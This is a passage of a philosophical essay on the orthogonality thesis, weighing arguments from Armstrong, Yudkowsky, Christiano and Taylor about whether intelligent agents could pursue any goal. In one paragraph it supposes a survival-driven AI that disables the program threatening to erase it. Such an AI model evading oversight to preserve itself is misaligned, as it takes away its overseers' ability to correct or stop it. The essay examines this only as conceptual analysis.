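No computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong needs another argument that capable agents with any goal could exist in our world. He imagines a super-agent with AIXI's resources and some goal G, whose task is to find the most effective design for a feasible AI that will achieve G. Armstrong says it doesn't matter that the super-agent is impossible, because if it can succeed in the thought experiment, the AI it designs can exist.

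The dispute is over whether the super-agent can succeed. Unlimited intelligence would let it find the best feasible design, but even that design might perform poorly. Suppose that, among all the AIs that would fit in one building, the best at curing diseases could do 90% as well as an ideal agent, and the best at making paperclips only 5%. The super-agent would find both, and the paperclip maker would not be very intelligent. There is no obvious reason to expect such a gap, but it is compatible with the thought experiment. The best paperclip maker might also have a different final goal, such as earning money, and make paperclips because someone pays it to.

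Armstrong then lists seven claims that anyone who denies the thesis must accept about some goal G. Two of them are that no evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent with goal G, and that a human society with huge resources would fail to design one even in a million years. He says these follow from the first claim, that no efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist. They show how much a critic has to deny, but they are not separate evidence.

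There is independent evidence against one item on the list, the claim that a well-resourced society highly motivated to achieve G could not do so. Armstrong thinks this claim contradicts everything we know about human nature. People organize themselves to carry out extremely varied tasks when they have a reason to. Their final goal may be money or safety, but the variety of these tasks suggests that the planning skills needed for one goal will serve many others.

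Most of Armstrong's remaining arguments don't assume a separate utility function, since people, neural networks and evolved programs don't seem to have one. He argues, for example, that an AI that copied a person's brain could have any goal that person has had. This may be his most convincing argument about human-level AI, because it doesn't depend on the formula or on a definition of intelligence. It covers the goals of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, but not goals that no human has had.

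To extend the range, Armstrong suggests joining two programs. One is a human-level AI that values its own survival above everything. The other measures progress towards goal G and erases the AI if progress is too slow, much as a gunman might force someone to fill in forms. By his informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so the combined system has goal G, but the AI inside it does not. The AI would stop working towards G as soon as it found a safe way to disable the other program, which a more intelligent AI would be more likely to do.

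Armstrong's argument for superintelligent AI uses an "Oracle", an AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask the Oracle what each action would lead to and choose the one that best achieved G, so the pair would act as a superintelligence with that goal. This is free combination with two machines, where the Oracle supplies the probabilities and the human-level AI supplies the utilities. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes a 2013 line from Yudkowsky about a similar construction. If a machine can work out how many paperclips each action would produce, then connecting its answers to something that acts on them makes an agent that seeks paperclips.

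The Oracle argument is strong for prediction, because an agent that plans well for one goal must be able to foresee the results of many actions. But planning also involves search. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has 10²⁰ versions, too many for a human-level AI to ask about one at a time. The AI would have to ask the Oracle to find a good plan for G, and the argument rests on the assumption that an Oracle could do this equally well for any goal.

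### Yudkowsky's strong form

Yudkowsky turns that assumption into a thesis with two forms. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form is that pursuing a goal for its own sake involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. (The "strong" version that Miller and colleagues reject is a different claim, about every environment.) The strong form doesn't imply that an agent could achieve an impossible goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

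Yudkowsky supports the strong form of the thesis by imagining aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips. They would remember to eat, and they would do any scientific research that helped. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same two factual questions as those people: how many paperclips a plan would produce, and how to find a plan that produces a lot. Yudkowsky thinks the agent doesn't disagree with us about ethics, because it never considers what is right, and that the thesis therefore doesn't imply that every goal is as good as any other.

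The strong form of Yudkowsky's thesis could be false. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake might need a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless they are, and the blind spot might make it worse at planning. Yudkowsky says that any special difficulty in keeping a goal, or in designing successors that share it, would count against the thesis. He could have protected it by treating such problems as part of the goal's own difficulty, but he wants it to be true in practice and not by definition.

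In the comments, Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's 99% confidence. He thought the only robust argument was that agents with unlimited computing power are probably orthogonal, which does not cover efficiency. He suggested several ways the strong form might fail. For example, a powerful agent may contain many internal processes that tend to spread at the expense of its overall goal. An agent that only wanted to expand its influence could let them spread, while one with a more specific goal would have to spend effort controlling them. Christiano thought orthogonality was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, so he expected most plausible failures to be bad news.

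How much this would matter depends on the size of the disadvantage. Christiano considers two projects racing to control the future, where each project's productivity varies randomly by a factor of about two. A project that is 5% less productive on average still has about a 48% chance of being ahead. By the same calculation, a project that is half as productive has about a 24% chance.

Yudkowsky answers the worry about efficiency with formal work on agents that can reason about their own successors. As of early 2017, these agents needed time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If that means 2^(2^n) steps, a statement of size 5 takes about 4 billion steps and one of size 7 takes about 3 × 10³⁸. He says that anyone who denies orthogonality must claim that researchers could make such agents efficient if the goal were to protect all sapient life, but never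 if it were to make paperclips.

That would be a strange claim to make without evidence, and nobody seems to have any. But an algorithm fast enough to use would have to replace nearly all of this calculation with shortcuts. Bounded agents save effort by learning what their goals require, so some shortcuts may work better for some goals than for others. The slow algorithm works equally well with every utility function, but this is little evidence that a fast one would.

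### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor rejects both the strong form and its opposite, which she calls the diagonality thesis and which holds that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Armstrong argues against a similar idea on the grounds that designers would try to stop their AI from changing its goal, so convergence would have to happen despite their efforts. Taylor proposes an intermediate view, the "obliqueness thesis", that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. She also denies that agents generally divide into a belief part that converges with more thought and a value part that thought doesn't change.

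Taylor reads the strong form as a claim about the length of an agent's program:

length of agent ≈ length of intelligence + length of goal + a constant

This would matter for probability because a random process produces shorter programs more often, and AIXI likewise gives them more weight. Taylor expects the equation to fail when a goal can reuse part of the agent's intelligence. Suppose a planner takes 5,000 bits and the goal of finding short proofs takes 60 bits on its own. If the planner already contains a program for checking proofs, the goal may add only 50 bits. The whole agent is then 10 bits shorter than the equation predicts, so a random process would produce it 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as often as predicted.

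The example refutes the equation but not the strong form as Yudkowsky wrote it, which claims that a goal brings no extra difficulty. It shows that an agent that values proofs can be shorter than the equation predicts, which doesn't make an agent that values paperclips any longer. If a planner can take any goal as an input, the full agent is never much longer than the planner plus the goal. But Taylor is right that some combinations of intelligence and goals would be far more common than others among random programs.

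She also argues from consistency that some preferences fit badly with high intelligence, such as those that would keep Omohundro's traveller driving in circles. Agents with little computing power can't calculate consistent probabilities and utilities, and highly intelligent agents have reasons to become more consistent. Yudkowsky's page includes a reply to a similar point from the sceptic. Excluding every agent with circular preferences would still leave one that cares about people and one that wants only paperclips, so consistency limits the form of a goal much more than its content.

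Logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, provides a harder argument to answer. A growing collection of small programs bets on the statements, a theorem prover settles the bets it can, and the market prices serve as probabilities. When a statement can't be proved or disproved from the chosen axioms, different versions of the algorithm can settle on different probabilities for it, so these probabilities don't converge on one value as ordinary beliefs should. The algorithm also keeps adjusting them to fit its other beliefs, so they don't stay fixed as a utility function should. Taylor points out that a utility function expressed in such statements would also shift as the agent thought for longer.

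Suppose an agent wants to paint a wall blue if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and green if it is false. After some calculation, the agent raises its probability that the conjecture is true from 0.4 to 0.9 and so switches from green to blue. If someone could eventually prove the conjecture, this is ordinary learning about how to achieve a fixed goal. If nobody could prove or disprove it, no proof would ever show which colour the goal required, so it is unclear whether the agent has learned what it wanted or changed what it wants.

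One commenter replied that the strong form already allows for this, because the difficulty belongs to the goal itself. That seems right for the painted wall. Counting paperclips doesn't normally depend on unprovable mathematics, so this kind of drift gives a paperclip maker little reason to change. Taylor could answer that the paperclip maker would have to decide what counts as a paperclip whenever its model of the world changed, and she doubts that any method of translating old goals into new models is fully satisfactory.

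Taylor makes a related point about the aliens who pay for paperclips. The story replaces a final goal with a belief about payment. People revise such beliefs as they learn more, and they would stop making paperclips if they found out that the aliens were lying. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have no such belief to revise. The story is therefore good evidence that the planning skills are available, but it isn't evidence about how stable the goal would be.

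Taylor's observations about people are easier to accept. Human brains don't seem to have a separate part for values that language and reflection don't affect, and thinking about ethics changes how some people live. This doesn't rule out a superintelligence whose knowledge and values are more cleanly separated, as Taylor notes, but it makes it harder to say which human values such a system should adopt.

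Another commenter thought that the weak form still held despite all of this, since an agent of any intelligence could in principle arrive at any coherent utility function defined over roughly the real world. Taylor also says that entities like paperclip maximizers seem possible, so most of her disagreement with Yudkowsky is about which combinations of intelligence and values are natural or likely. She guesses that the two are about 3 degrees apart, which would make them almost diagonal, while a commenter guessed 60 degrees. Taylor admits that it is unclear what her number measures.

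The question is precise only if it specifies which agents to count. Random programs, evolved agents and the AIs that people choose to build could each have a different mix of goals. The weak form would be true even if just one in a billion highly intelligent agents wanted only paperclips. Even if no other agent had that goal, someone could deliberately build one that did.
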